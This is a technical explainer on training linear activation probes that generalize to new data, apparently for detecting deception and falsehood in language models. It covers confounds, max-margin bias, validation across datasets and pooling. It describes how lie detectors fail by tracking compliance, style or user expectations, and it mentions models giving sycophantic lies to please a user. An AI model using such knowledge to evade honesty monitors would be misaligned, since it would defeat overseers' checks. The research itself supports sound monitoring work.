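# Training probes that hold up on new data: pooling, group weighting, invariance penalties, regularization and projection

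## What a probe is and how it learns the wrong direction

A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list at every layer. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector x with d coordinates, and d is in the thousands in large models.

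A probe is a small classifier that takes this vector and predicts something about the text or the network's own behaviour, such as whether a statement is true or whether an answer is a lie. Researchers run the unchanged network over labelled examples, store the activations and fit the probe on them. Most probes are linear. They multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and add a constant b, which gives a score w·x + b. A score above zero counts as a yes. The weight vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an example lies along it. It should measure the target concept, whose label y is +1 or −1.

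*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes linear probes as standard tools that take little compute to train, but which appear to learn spurious correlations in practice. The training objective explains how this happens.

An example's margin is its label times the probe's score, m = y(w·x + b). The margin is positive when the probe is right, and larger when it is right by more. Logistic loss is log(1 + e^−m), which equals 0.69 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at 3 and about 3.05 at −3, so a confident mistake adds far more loss than a confident success. Plain training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the w and b with the lowest average loss over all training examples.

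Most people add a penalty on large weights. L2 regularization adds τ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights times a constant τ that the researcher chooses. The penalty on a given weight is the same for every coordinate, whatever the coordinate's scale. A coordinate with values around 5 therefore needs only a fifth of the weight to contribute as much to the score as one with values around 1, and it incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. This advantage for large-scale coordinates causes much of the trouble described later.

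Accuracy depends on the threshold, so probe papers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is inverted. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) fitted earlier detectors to the language model Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on a set where correct answers broke a formatting instruction and false answers obeyed it. All but one of the detectors fell below 0.5, most of them below 0.2, which suggests that these probes track compliance with instructions more than truth.

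Compliance here is a confound, a feature (written a) that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. An environment is a source of data, such as a dataset, a domain or a style of prompt, with its own strength of correlation between confound and label. A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and confound value. The lie detector has four groups: true answers that comply, true answers that do not, false answers that comply and false answers that do not. A minority group is one whose confound value is not the usual one for its label in the training data. Average accuracy can be high even when the probe gets every minority-group example wrong, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the probe does worst.

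### The running example

One small dataset serves to work through every remedy. It simplifies a synthetic one from Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, by keeping only the two coordinates that carry information. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The confound a is also +1 or −1 and agrees with y in 90% of examples, so their correlation ρ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The coordinates are

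- core coordinate: y plus noise of standard deviation 0.1
- confound coordinate: 5 × (a plus noise of standard deviation 0.1)

| Group | Share of training data | Core coordinate, about | Confound coordinate, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = +1, a = +1 | 45% | +1 | +5 |
| y = −1, a = −1 | 45% | −1 | −5 |
| y = +1, a = −1 (minority) | 5% | +1 | −5 |
| y = −1, a = +1 (minority) | 5% | −1 | +5 |

Both coordinates have mean zero. The core coordinate has variance 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, and the confound coordinate has variance 25 × 1.01 = 25.25. Their covariance is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The covariance with the label is 1 for the core coordinate and 4 for the confound coordinate, written as the vector (1, 4).

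The confound looks four times as good as the core coordinate when judged by covariance with the label, but it is clearly less accurate. The sign of the core coordinate is practically always right, since the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to flip it, while the sign of the confound coordinate is right 90% of the time. A probe on the confound alone has an AUROC of 0.9 in this environment. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 in an environment where confound and label agree half the time, and to 0.1 where they agree in only 10% of cases. These environments differ only in how often y and a coincide, and Holstege and colleagues set up their training and test data in the same way.

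With only these two coordinates, plain training can find the core one. Any weight on the confound increases the margin of the 90% and reduces the margin of the 10% by the same amount, and no third coordinate can offset that reduction. To fit all four groups well, the probe has to rely almost entirely on the core coordinate.

That holds when the L2 penalty is weak. A very strong penalty keeps w close to zero, where the loss is almost linear, so the best w points along the covariance with the label, (1, 4). The margin is then proportional to 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 for a typical majority example and 1 − 4 × 5 = −19 for a typical exception, which the probe misclassifies. Heavy regularization can make a probe fail with only two coordinates, but failure is more common with light regularization and far too many coordinates.

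### Separable data and the max-margin solution

Activations have thousands of coordinates, and probe datasets often hold only hundreds or thousands of examples. Such data are usually linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly. When there are at least as many coordinates as examples, nearly any dataset is separable, even with random labels, because giving n examples chosen scores means solving n linear equations with at least n adjustable weights. Some datasets are larger, such as the 129,776 responses used to train one of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested. A large dataset can also be separable if the concept lies cleanly along some direction, as it does in the running example.

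On separable data the average loss has no minimum. Take any w that gets every example right and double it, and every margin doubles and the loss falls. Only the direction of w affects the predictions, so the thing to ask is which direction training picks as w grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly moves w a small step downhill on the loss. The direction converges to the max-margin solution, which solves

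minimize ‖w‖² subject to y·(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its boundary separates the classes and lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Training with an L2 penalty approaches the same boundary as the penalty's strength shrinks toward zero.

Convergence to the max-margin direction is slow. After t steps the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance to that direction has fallen only as 1/log t, so a real probe stops before reaching it. Soudry and colleagues also note that a different optimizer, such as Adam, can change which direction the probe converges to. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which traces a model's behaviour to particular features, leaves a logistic probe out of its main analysis, arguing that the features such a probe relies on are not well defined until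 someone fixes a regularization strength. The objection is fair in practice, although the limit is well defined in theory.

### Why thousands of coordinates make it worse

The max-margin problem favours short weight vectors, whether or not they track the target concept. With extra coordinates, a shorter vector can separate the training data while pointing in the wrong direction.

Holstege and colleagues add q coordinates of pure noise to the core and confound coordinates. The noise has a total variance of 400 for any q. When q is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so adding a small multiple of one training example's noise vector to w raises that example's margin and barely changes the others. The probe thereby memorizes the example, and raising its margin by s adds s²/400 to ‖w‖².

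Now take 1,000 training examples, 100 of them exceptions, and ignore the small noise in the core and confound coordinates. Here are three probes that all give every training example a margin of at least 1:

| Probe | Weights on core and confound | Squared length of w | Result on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | right |
| Confound only, exceptions memorized | 0 and 0.2 | 0.04 + 100 × 4/400 = 1.04 | wrong |
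| Half and half, exceptions memorized | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.01 + 100 × 1/400 = 0.51 | coin toss |

The half-and-half probe is by far the shortest, and the true optimum under these assumptions is close to it, with a squared length of about 0.48. The half-and-half probe's two contributions add up to 1 on a majority example but cancel on an exception, so during training it reaches the margin on exceptions by memorizing their noise. This gives it 100% training accuracy, but its predictions on new exceptions are at chance because their noise is different.

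Having few examples hurts because each memorized exception adds 1/400 to the probe's squared length, so memorizing a few adds little. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 exceptions, the half-and-half probe would have a squared length of 0.26 + 1,000/400 = 2.76, and training would favor the much shorter core-only probe, still at 1.00. Having few noise coordinates also helps, because the noise vectors then overlap and memorizing one example changes the probe's output on the others.

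Holstege and colleagues simulated the full version of this, noise in every coordinate included. They drew 1,000 training examples, let the number of noise coordinates grow, fitted a logistic regression, and tested it in an environment where confound and label agree only half the time, averaging over 100 repetitions. Plain training failed there. As the noise coordinates multiplied, there came to be enough of them to fit the 10% of exceptions, and the confound took care of the remaining examples. (Their proposed cure, whitening, rescales the activations before the fit.)

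A probe can learn the wrong direction even when it has more examples than coordinates. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in an earlier, nearly identical simulation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates. One core coordinate equaled the label exactly, so it alone could separate the data perfectly. Another coordinate was a confound of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. After training, the probe had 100% accuracy on the training set but less than 40% on a test set where the confound agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the confound agreed with the label and about 30% when it disagreed.

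Their proof explains why 298 noise coordinates are enough. It constructs a weight vector by adding up the noise vectors of the exceptions, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's margin then grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with the square root of that number. If there are few exceptions, the probe can therefore memorize them even when the number of coordinates is well below the number of examples. The confound also has to be large, so that the probe can use it with only a small weight. Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence on the confound with L2 regularization.

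A max-margin probe can rely on a confound because the confound is larger in scale than the concept, or because it is less noisy. The confound isn't less noisy in the running example, but it could easily be for a concept like truthfulness. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed a setting where both coordinates have the same scale but the concept coordinate is much noisier. A probe that uses the concept coordinate must memorize the fixed fraction of training examples that noise pushes to the wrong side, while a probe that uses the confound must memorize only the exceptions, where the confound and the label disagree. If exceptions are rare enough, the probe that uses the confound has the shorter weight vector. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with enough noise coordinates, the max-margin probe then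 misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples in the worst group. The proof requires extreme conditions (at most one exception in 2,001 examples), so it establishes the mechanism but gives little idea of how often it affects real probes.

In both accounts, nothing in training corrects the mistake. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) argues that once memorization has brought the training loss to zero, the loss no longer pushes the model toward a pattern that would carry over to new data.

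### Five families of remedy

Some remedies change which examples the probe is trained on or how much each one counts, others change the objective, and others change the activations before fitting. They also differ in what a researcher must know beforehand, which often decides the choice, because labels for a confound are expensive and researchers can't label a confound they haven't thought of. The difference in means in the fourth row is the vector from the average activation of the negative class to that of the positive class. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as a simple probe direction with no parameters to tune.

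| Remedy | What one needs to know | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling several source datasets | Dataset identity, to choose and balance the sources | The training data, so that the confound agrees with the label less consistently |
| Weighting groups | Confound labels, or dataset identity as a stand-in | How much each example counts in the loss |
| Penalizing differences between environments | Dataset identity | The objective, which gains a term for behaving differently across environments |
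| Pulling toward the difference in means, or whitening | Nothing about the confound | Which directions are cheap for the probe to use |
| Projection | A confound direction, usually estimated from confound labels | The activations, which lose that direction before the fit |

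## Setting up environments, groups and a held-out test

Most remedies require the researcher to divide the data into environments or groups before fitting the probe. Every remedy needs a test on a dataset not used for fitting.

### Choosing environments

The easiest split is by source dataset, which needs no extra labelling. One can also split by topic, style (length, format, tone) or the method used to elicit the behaviour, such as telling the model to play a liar or having a user press it to agree.

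However the data is split into environments, the correlation between confound and label has to differ between them. Suppose the core coordinate in the running example were much noisier, so that its sign was right only 85% of the time. If the confound agrees with the label in 90% of examples in each of two environments, it is the better predictor in both, and comparing them can't show that it is a confound. If it agrees in 90% of examples in one environment and 70% in the other, its average accuracy drops to 80%. The core coordinate stays at 85% in both, so it is now more accurate on average as well as more stable.

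A held-out test can miss a confound that is present in every group. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but the same probes did little better than chance on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One dataset contained answers that the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The other placed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest before each statement, so that false statements, rather than true ones, met the user's expectations. A probe trained on this second dataset tended to rank false ordinary statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. Truth and the user's expectations probably coincide in all five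 ordinary types. If so, holding out one type at a time would give good scores without revealing the confound.

The share of positive examples should also be similar in every environment. If most lies come from one dataset and most honest answers from another, combining the datasets creates a new confound, because anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label.

### Forming groups

Groups come from a table of label against confound. For 1,000 examples of the running example it looks like this:

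| | Confound +1 | Confound −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1 | 450 | 50 (minority) |
| Label −1 | 50 (minority) | 450 |

A probe that reads only the confound gets 900 of these examples right, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, treat each environment as a mixture of the same groups in different proportions. Accuracy in an environment is then a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst-group accuracy. For example, the half-and-half probe of the previous section is at chance only on new exceptions, so its worst-group accuracy is 50%. Its overall accuracy is 95% where confound and label agree in 90% of examples, 75% where they agree in half and 55% where they agree in 10%. The lower bound holds only while new data consist of the same groups. When test data come from populations that training never covered,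 which Qiao and Low call a domain shift, only a held-out dataset is informative.

Small minority groups make worst-group accuracy hard to measure. With 50 examples in a group, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 points. If the researcher sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, a group of that size has only 10 test examples, and the standard error rises to 16 points. Collecting extra minority examples for the test set alone is often worthwhile. Each additional two-valued confound doubles the number of groups, so three confounds and a two-valued label give 16 groups, some of which may be empty.

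### Leaving one dataset out

Suppose a researcher has six datasets and wants to choose among eight layers and five penalty strengths, which makes 40 combinations. The procedure is:

1. Set one dataset aside and don't use it for any decision.
2. For each combination, fit a probe on four of the remaining five datasets and score it on the fifth. Rotate until each of the five has been the one scored, and average the five scores.
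3. Take the combination with the best average and refit the probe on all five datasets.
4. Score this probe once on the dataset set aside in step 1.
5. Put that dataset back, set aside another, and repeat until all six have had their turn.

This takes 6 × 5 × 40 = 1,200 fits plus six refits, which is practical for linear probes. Anything else that depends on data, such as the means and variances for standardizing activations or the threshold for predicting yes, also has to come from the training datasets. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, which is fine because the six scores measure the whole procedure, including how it chooses a layer.

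Scoring the held-out test only once matters because researchers who see the result are tempted to change something and try again. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarks of this kind contradictory because researchers evaluate on the same supposedly unseen domains many times.

The report should give the worst of the six scores as well as the mean. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) illustrates why with two classifiers. One has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and the other has no error on half the domains and an error of 0.5 on the rest. The second has the lower average error, 0.25, even though an error of 0.5 on a two-class task is no better than guessing.

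The worst score can also favor a model that relies on a spurious correlation. In an example from *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024), such a model has a worst performance of 0.80, while one that relies on the stable correlation gets 0.75. This can happen when the confound is still fairly accurate in every domain tested. The worst score reveals reliance on a confound only if the confound's link with the label breaks in at least one dataset.

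### Why choosing settings is the hard part

In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose settings using validation examples that resemble the test data. Here no such examples exist, so any rule for choosing settings depends on an assumption about how new data will relate to old. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) made this argument in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and built a benchmark, DomainBed, to measure how much the rule matters. Domain generalization means training on several environments, called domains, to do well on an unseen one.

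They compared plain training with 13 specialized methods on seven image datasets, each time hiding one domain and training on the others. Each method got 20 random draws of its settings for every hidden domain, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all. They picked settings by three rules:

- Training-domain validation uses held-back examples from the training domains, and assumes that new data will resemble them.
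- Leave-one-domain-out validation is step 2 above. It assumes that all domains come from one larger population of domains.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison and say that it is not a valid way to benchmark.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for plain training and three of the specialized methods. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across domains. IRM penalizes features whose best classifier differs between domains, and GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

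| Rule for choosing settings | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beats plain training by more than one point. CORAL exceeds that margin in their leave-one-domain-out results, where it is 1.8 points ahead, but they found none of the improvements statistically significant. Changing the model-selection rule moves plain training's average by up to 5.5 points, far more than switching from plain training to the best specialized method does.

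The dataset most like the running example is Colored MNIST, a two-class task with handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. With training-domain validation, plain training gets 51.5% and IRM gets 52.0%, both close to chance. With test-domain validation, plain training gets 57.8% and IRM gets 67.7%. IRM can evidently find a much better solution, but training-domain validation doesn't identify the settings that produce it. Many specialized methods are equivalent to plain training when their penalty is zero, and validation on data that contain the confound will often select a low penalty.

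Plain training does 3.4 points worse with leave-one-dataset-out selection than with training-domain validation, but most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy falls to 36.7%. On the other six datasets the average gap is about 1.5 points. One reason to prefer leave-one-dataset-out selection for probes is that validation on familiar data can hardly separate candidates that are all nearly perfect on it. Ying and colleagues' probes all had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Selection on held-out datasets works less well when there are few of them. With four datasets, the probes in step 2 train on only two, and according to the survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), results depend heavily on which domain is used for validation. Averaging over every choice of validation dataset, as in step 2, reduces that problem but doesn't remove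 it.

### Later benchmarks

DomainBed is weaker evidence about probes than its size suggests. Its models were whole image networks rather than probes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also noted in the first version of the study, from 2020, that the domain probably doesn't influence an image's label in any dataset except Colored MNIST. The other six datasets therefore provide little evidence about a confound whose link with the label changes.

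Later studies mostly found that plain training is hard to beat, but with more exceptions. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranks ten methods under the old protocol and two stricter ones. Plain training came sixth, sixth and fifth. SWAD, which looks for flat regions of the loss and doesn't use the differences between domains, came first under all three protocols, beating plain training by 2.0 to 3.3 points. IRM and GroupDRO ranked below plain training under all three. Qiao and Low found that IRM and GroupDRO, unlike plain training, resist label noise in synthetic data with a strong spurious correlation, but they saw no clear advantage on real datasets. They suspect that the failure of plain training is milder in practice than in theory.

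For the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine, for example, video and sound. They call the gains over plain training marginal, which understates some of their results. The best method reached 78.2% on machine fault diagnosis, against 69.9% for plain training, and the best on kitchen videos with sound and motion data was 5 points ahead. On sentiment analysis the lead was 1 point. The best method also varied, so someone choosing one in advance could not count on the larger gains. MBCD, for example, was best on kitchen videos with sound, at 64.9% against 59.8% for plain training, but fell below plain training on fault diagnosis.

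*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports more negative results. In one of its two settings, no alternative objective significantly beat plain training, and several were significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly from plain training. None of these benchmarks tests linear probes on language models, so they can't settle which remedy suits a probe. They do give reason to include a strong plain-training baseline and to be somewhat suspicious of small gains.

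### Results that only look out-of-distribution

One common leak is to pool several datasets and then cross-validate on the pool. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on about 80% of every dataset and is tested on the remaining 20%, so every test example comes from a dataset the probe was trained on. Ying and colleagues scored their joint truth probe this way. The result supports their claim that one direction can work for all the datasets, but it can't show how the probe would do on another kind of lie. When they trained on other truth types and tested on sycophantic answers, the AUROC for the same Llama model was 0.62.

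Choosing the layer by its cross-dataset score is harder to spot, because the probe never trains on the test dataset. Ying and colleagues chose their layer, type of probe and way of combining tokens by how well probes transferred among the five truth types, and then reported transfer among the same five. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. If 16 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring layer would appear about 0.035 better than it is. Neighbouring layers' scores have similar errors, so the true inflation is usually smaller. The scores on sycophantic and inverted statements don't have this problem, since those datasets were not used to make these choices.

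The test dataset's labels can also influence a probe through the choice of subspace. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* trains the probe's weights on source data alone, but uses labelled target examples to search for the activation components the probe may use. Yoo and Skapars rightly call the score an upper bound and "not an unbiased OOD estimate". They cross-validated the search so that it isn't scored on the examples that guided it, but the subspace is still fitted to the target dataset.

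Choosing settings on the test domain inflates scores by an amount that depends on the data. Yu and colleagues compared settings chosen on the test domain with settings chosen on training domains and found a difference of 0.07 to 1.26 points. When one choice had to serve three test domains, the difference shrank to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. On Colored MNIST, though, the same kind of leak raised IRM's score by almost 16 points. The leak matters most where a confound reverses, which is also where researchers most need an accurate score.

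The underlying network may also have been trained on data like the test set, even if the probe was not. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that training data collected from the whole web cover so many domains that they may include supposedly unseen test domains. Probe developers can rarely rule this out, but test examples written after the network's training data were collected are safer.

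### How much a handful of datasets can show

Suppose a probe has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55 on five held-out datasets of 1,000 examples each, for a mean of 0.80. Resampling the examples within each dataset gives a 95% interval of about ±0.01. This interval reflects only how much the mean would change with new examples from the same five datasets. It doesn't measure how well the probe will do on a new dataset, which is what someone who wants to use it elsewhere needs to know.

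The variance of the mean over D datasets with n examples each is roughly

(variance between datasets)/D + (variance from sampling examples)/(D × n).

Adding examples shrinks only the second term. In the made-up case, the standard deviation between datasets is 0.16, so the standard error of the mean is 0.16/√5 = 0.07. With five datasets, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 0.60 to 1.00. Halving the standard error would take four times as many datasets.

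The corresponding bootstrap draws five datasets with replacement, recomputes the mean and repeats this many times. It treats the dataset as the unit, as leaving datasets out does, but with only five datasets its intervals are somewhat too narrow. Resampling training runs has the same flaw as resampling examples. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) resamples 540 runs that cover only 12 held-out domains, so its intervals describe those domains much better than they describe a new one.

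The number of datasets can overstate the evidence. Yoo and Skapars test on three datasets, but two are versions of the same insider-trading scenario. Leave-one-dataset-out scores also aren't fully independent, because the probes share most of their training data.

Comparing two methods is easier than estimating how good either is, because a hard dataset tends to be hard for both. A researcher can take the difference between the methods on each dataset and check how consistent it is. If a remedy made no difference, it would beat plain training on all five of five independent datasets with probability 1/32, or about 3%. With three datasets the probability is 1/8, so even winning on all three is weak evidence that the remedy helps.

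## Pooling many source datasets

The most direct remedy is to fit one probe to several datasets combined. This requires no confound labels and no new training objective. It helps when the correlation between confound and label differs between datasets, because a feature that correlates with true statements in one dataset and false statements in another does little to help a probe fit both.

### What pooling does to a confound

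The effect is easy to calculate for a difference-in-means probe. In the running example, the core coordinate averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, while the confound coordinate averages 5ρ and −5ρ, where ρ is the correlation between confound and label. Half the difference in means is therefore (1, 5ρ), or (1, 4) when ρ = 0.8. Pooling datasets of equal size, each half positive and half negative, makes ρ the average of their correlations. A typical minority example with label +1 has coordinates (1, −5), so its score is 1 − 25ρ, which must be positive for the probe to classify it correctly.

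| Correlations in the pooled datasets | Average | Probe direction | Score of a minority example with label +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | (1, 4) | −19 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 | (1, 2) | −9 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 0 | (1, 0) | +1 |
| 0.8 in one dataset, 0 in 39 others | 0.02 | (1, 0.1) | +0.5 |

Adding a dataset in which the confound is unrelated to the label halves the confound's weight, but the probe still misclassifies the minority groups. It classifies them correctly only when the average correlation between the confound and the label falls below 0.04. Adding one dataset with a correlation of −0.8 is enough, but it would take at least 20 datasets with no correlation. If the correlation is 0.8 in every dataset, pooling doesn't change the probe's direction.

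Dataset size matters too, because the average is weighted by the number of examples. Pooling 3,000 examples at 0.8 with 1,000 at −0.8 gives an average of 0.4, no better than the second row of the table. Researchers can avoid this by taking the same number of examples from each dataset or weighting the datasets equally.

Logistic regression needs less variation than the difference in means does. In the earlier setting, with 1,000 training examples and a very large number of noise coordinates, a probe that relies on the confound has to memorize the exceptions. If half the examples instead come from a dataset with a correlation of 0.8 and half from one with no correlation, the number of exceptions rises from 100 to 300. In the max-margin solution, the core coordinate then contributes about 0.68 to the margin of a majority example and the confound about 0.13, compared with 0.48 and 0.41 before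 pooling. A new exception therefore scores about 0.55 instead of 0.07, and the probe classifies it correctly, while the difference in means trained on the same data does not.

### Unequal label balance

When pooled datasets have different shares of true statements, part of the offset between the datasets enters the probe direction. Suppose that datasets A and B are equally large, and that 80% of the statements in A are true but only 20% of those in B. Because the datasets differ in topic, length and format, their activations lie around different centres, m_A and m_B. The true statements average 0.8 m_A + 0.2 m_B plus a shift due to truth, and the false ones average 0.2 m_A + 0.8 m_B minus the same shift. Subtracting the false average from the true one leaves 0.6 (m_A − m_B) in the probe direction, which is 60% of the offset between the datasets.

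If we replace the confound in the running example with a coordinate that is +3 throughout A and −3 throughout B, half the difference in means is 1 on the core coordinate and 1.8 on the new one. A false statement in A then scores −1 + 1.8 × 3 = 4.4, so the probe classifies it as true. The probe classifies everything in A as true and everything in B as false, for an accuracy of 80%. The AUROC within each dataset is still perfect, because the new coordinate is constant there, so someone who checks AUROC one dataset at a time won't notice the problem. It will appear in a new dataset where the coordinate varies between statements.

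The simplest fix is to balance the labels within every dataset by dropping or weighting examples. Ying and colleagues balanced most of their data, with about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of four truth types. The alternative is to center each dataset before fitting. Subtracting a dataset's overall mean removes the offset, but in an unbalanced dataset it also removes some of the target concept. In A, it moves true statements from +1 to 0.4 on the core coordinate and false ones from −1 to −1.6. Subtracting the midpoint between the two class means avoids this. Neither fix works for a dataset that contains only lies or only honest answers, since nothing in it separates the label from the dataset's other properties. They also don't help with a confound that correlates with the label inside each dataset.

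A researcher can center new, unlabelled data by subtracting the mean of a batch, but if most examples in the batch are true, the threshold will be off. Leaving the new data uncentered preserves the ranking within each dataset, though the threshold may also need adjusting.

### Truth probes trained on one domain or on all

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives an early example of data chosen to weaken a confound. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text worked well on Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. Truth probes transferred better when their training data paired statements with their opposites. Adding negated statements about cities to ordinary ones mostly improved accuracy on other negated statements. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones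 also helped, even though neither kind of comparison looks much like the test datasets.

Ying and colleagues give the fullest account of how probes transfer between domains. Their single-domain truth probes did little better than chance on sycophantic answers. To collect these answers, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions without any context, then asked them again with the user presented as a made-up expert who gave a biography and a preferred answer. An answer counts as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert. In the honest counterpart, the question and biography are the same, but the expert prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so neither the biography nor the agreement can predict the label.

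A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe for each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But because they trained the joint probe on every domain, including sycophantic lying, its scores don't show whether pooling helps with an unfamiliar kind of lie.

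The model's post-training, as well as the probe's training data, may contribute to the problem. Probes trained on other truth types had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic answers in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in an 8B chat model, but 0.74 in the base models, which had not been post-trained into chat assistants. Post-training apparently moved the activations for sycophantic lies away from those for other falsehoods. A pool collected for one version of a model may therefore cover less of the relevant variation in the next.

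### Why some probes transfer

Ying and colleagues also looked for a measure of similarity between two probes that would explain which ones transfer. They compared the ordinary cosine of the angle between weight vectors with a version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of probes trained on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in B, the test dataset. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on B. Directions in which the activations hardly vary have almost no effect on it.

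In the running example, the ordinary cosine between the ideal probe (1, 0) and the confounded probe (1, 4) is 0.24, whatever the data. The correlation between their scores changes with the test data, as transfer does. It is 0.81 in the training environment, where ρ is 0.8, but only 0.05 where the confound is unrelated to the label.

Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The cosine does poorly because activations with 8,192 coordinates vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and a probe's weights along the other directions are largely noise. Probes for definitional and empirical truth had a cosine near zero, yet one reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the other's data. This weakens one argument in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which uses low cosines between probes as evidence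 that models encode truthfulness separately for each task. It does not explain the transfer failures reported in that paper.

An R² of 0.98 is partly expected, because the probe trained on the test dataset ranks that dataset almost perfectly, and any probe with closely matching scores must rank it well too. Computing the similarity also requires labels from the test dataset, since w_B is trained on them. The similarity can therefore help explain why a probe failed on a labelled dataset, but it can't be used to predict whether a pooled probe will work on an unlabelled one.

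### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. They extracted the directions in stages with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction from the activations. They started with probes trained on all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by some of the domains, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. These last probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

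The exact number of directions isn't reliable, because the main text describes removing 14 shared directions before the final stage, while the appendix figures give 21 or 22. A separate analysis, based on erasing one truth type and retraining the probes, suggests that most of the shared structure belongs to groups of three to six domains rather than to all of them or to one.

Averaging across pooled datasets cancels confounds, but it also weakens genuine evidence found in only one domain. If a direction indicates truth in one of ten equally large datasets and is unrelated to truth in the others, the pooled difference in means gives it a tenth of the weight it would get in a probe for that domain. The joint probe lost little from this weakening in Ying and colleagues' tests, but it could lose more where the general direction is weak.

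### Adding writing styles

Researchers can also add variety by rerunning the datasets they already have under different conditions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) did this with writing style. He asked Gemma 3 models factual questions, with a system prompt that told the model to answer either honestly or falsely, and trained a probe to distinguish the honest answers from the false ones. The probe was nearly perfect on ordinary answers but did much worse when the model had to write in one of eight styles, such as pirate or sarcastic. Kumar attributes the drop to small differences in wording between the answers to the two prompts, which the probe learned and the style instructions overwrote.

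He then trained probes on the ordinary data plus four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested them on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The paper compares the results with the earlier average over eight styles, but it also contains a fairer comparison:

| Mean AUROC | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, no added styles, eight test styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
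| Augmentation experiment, no added styles, four unseen styles | 0.916 | 0.921 |
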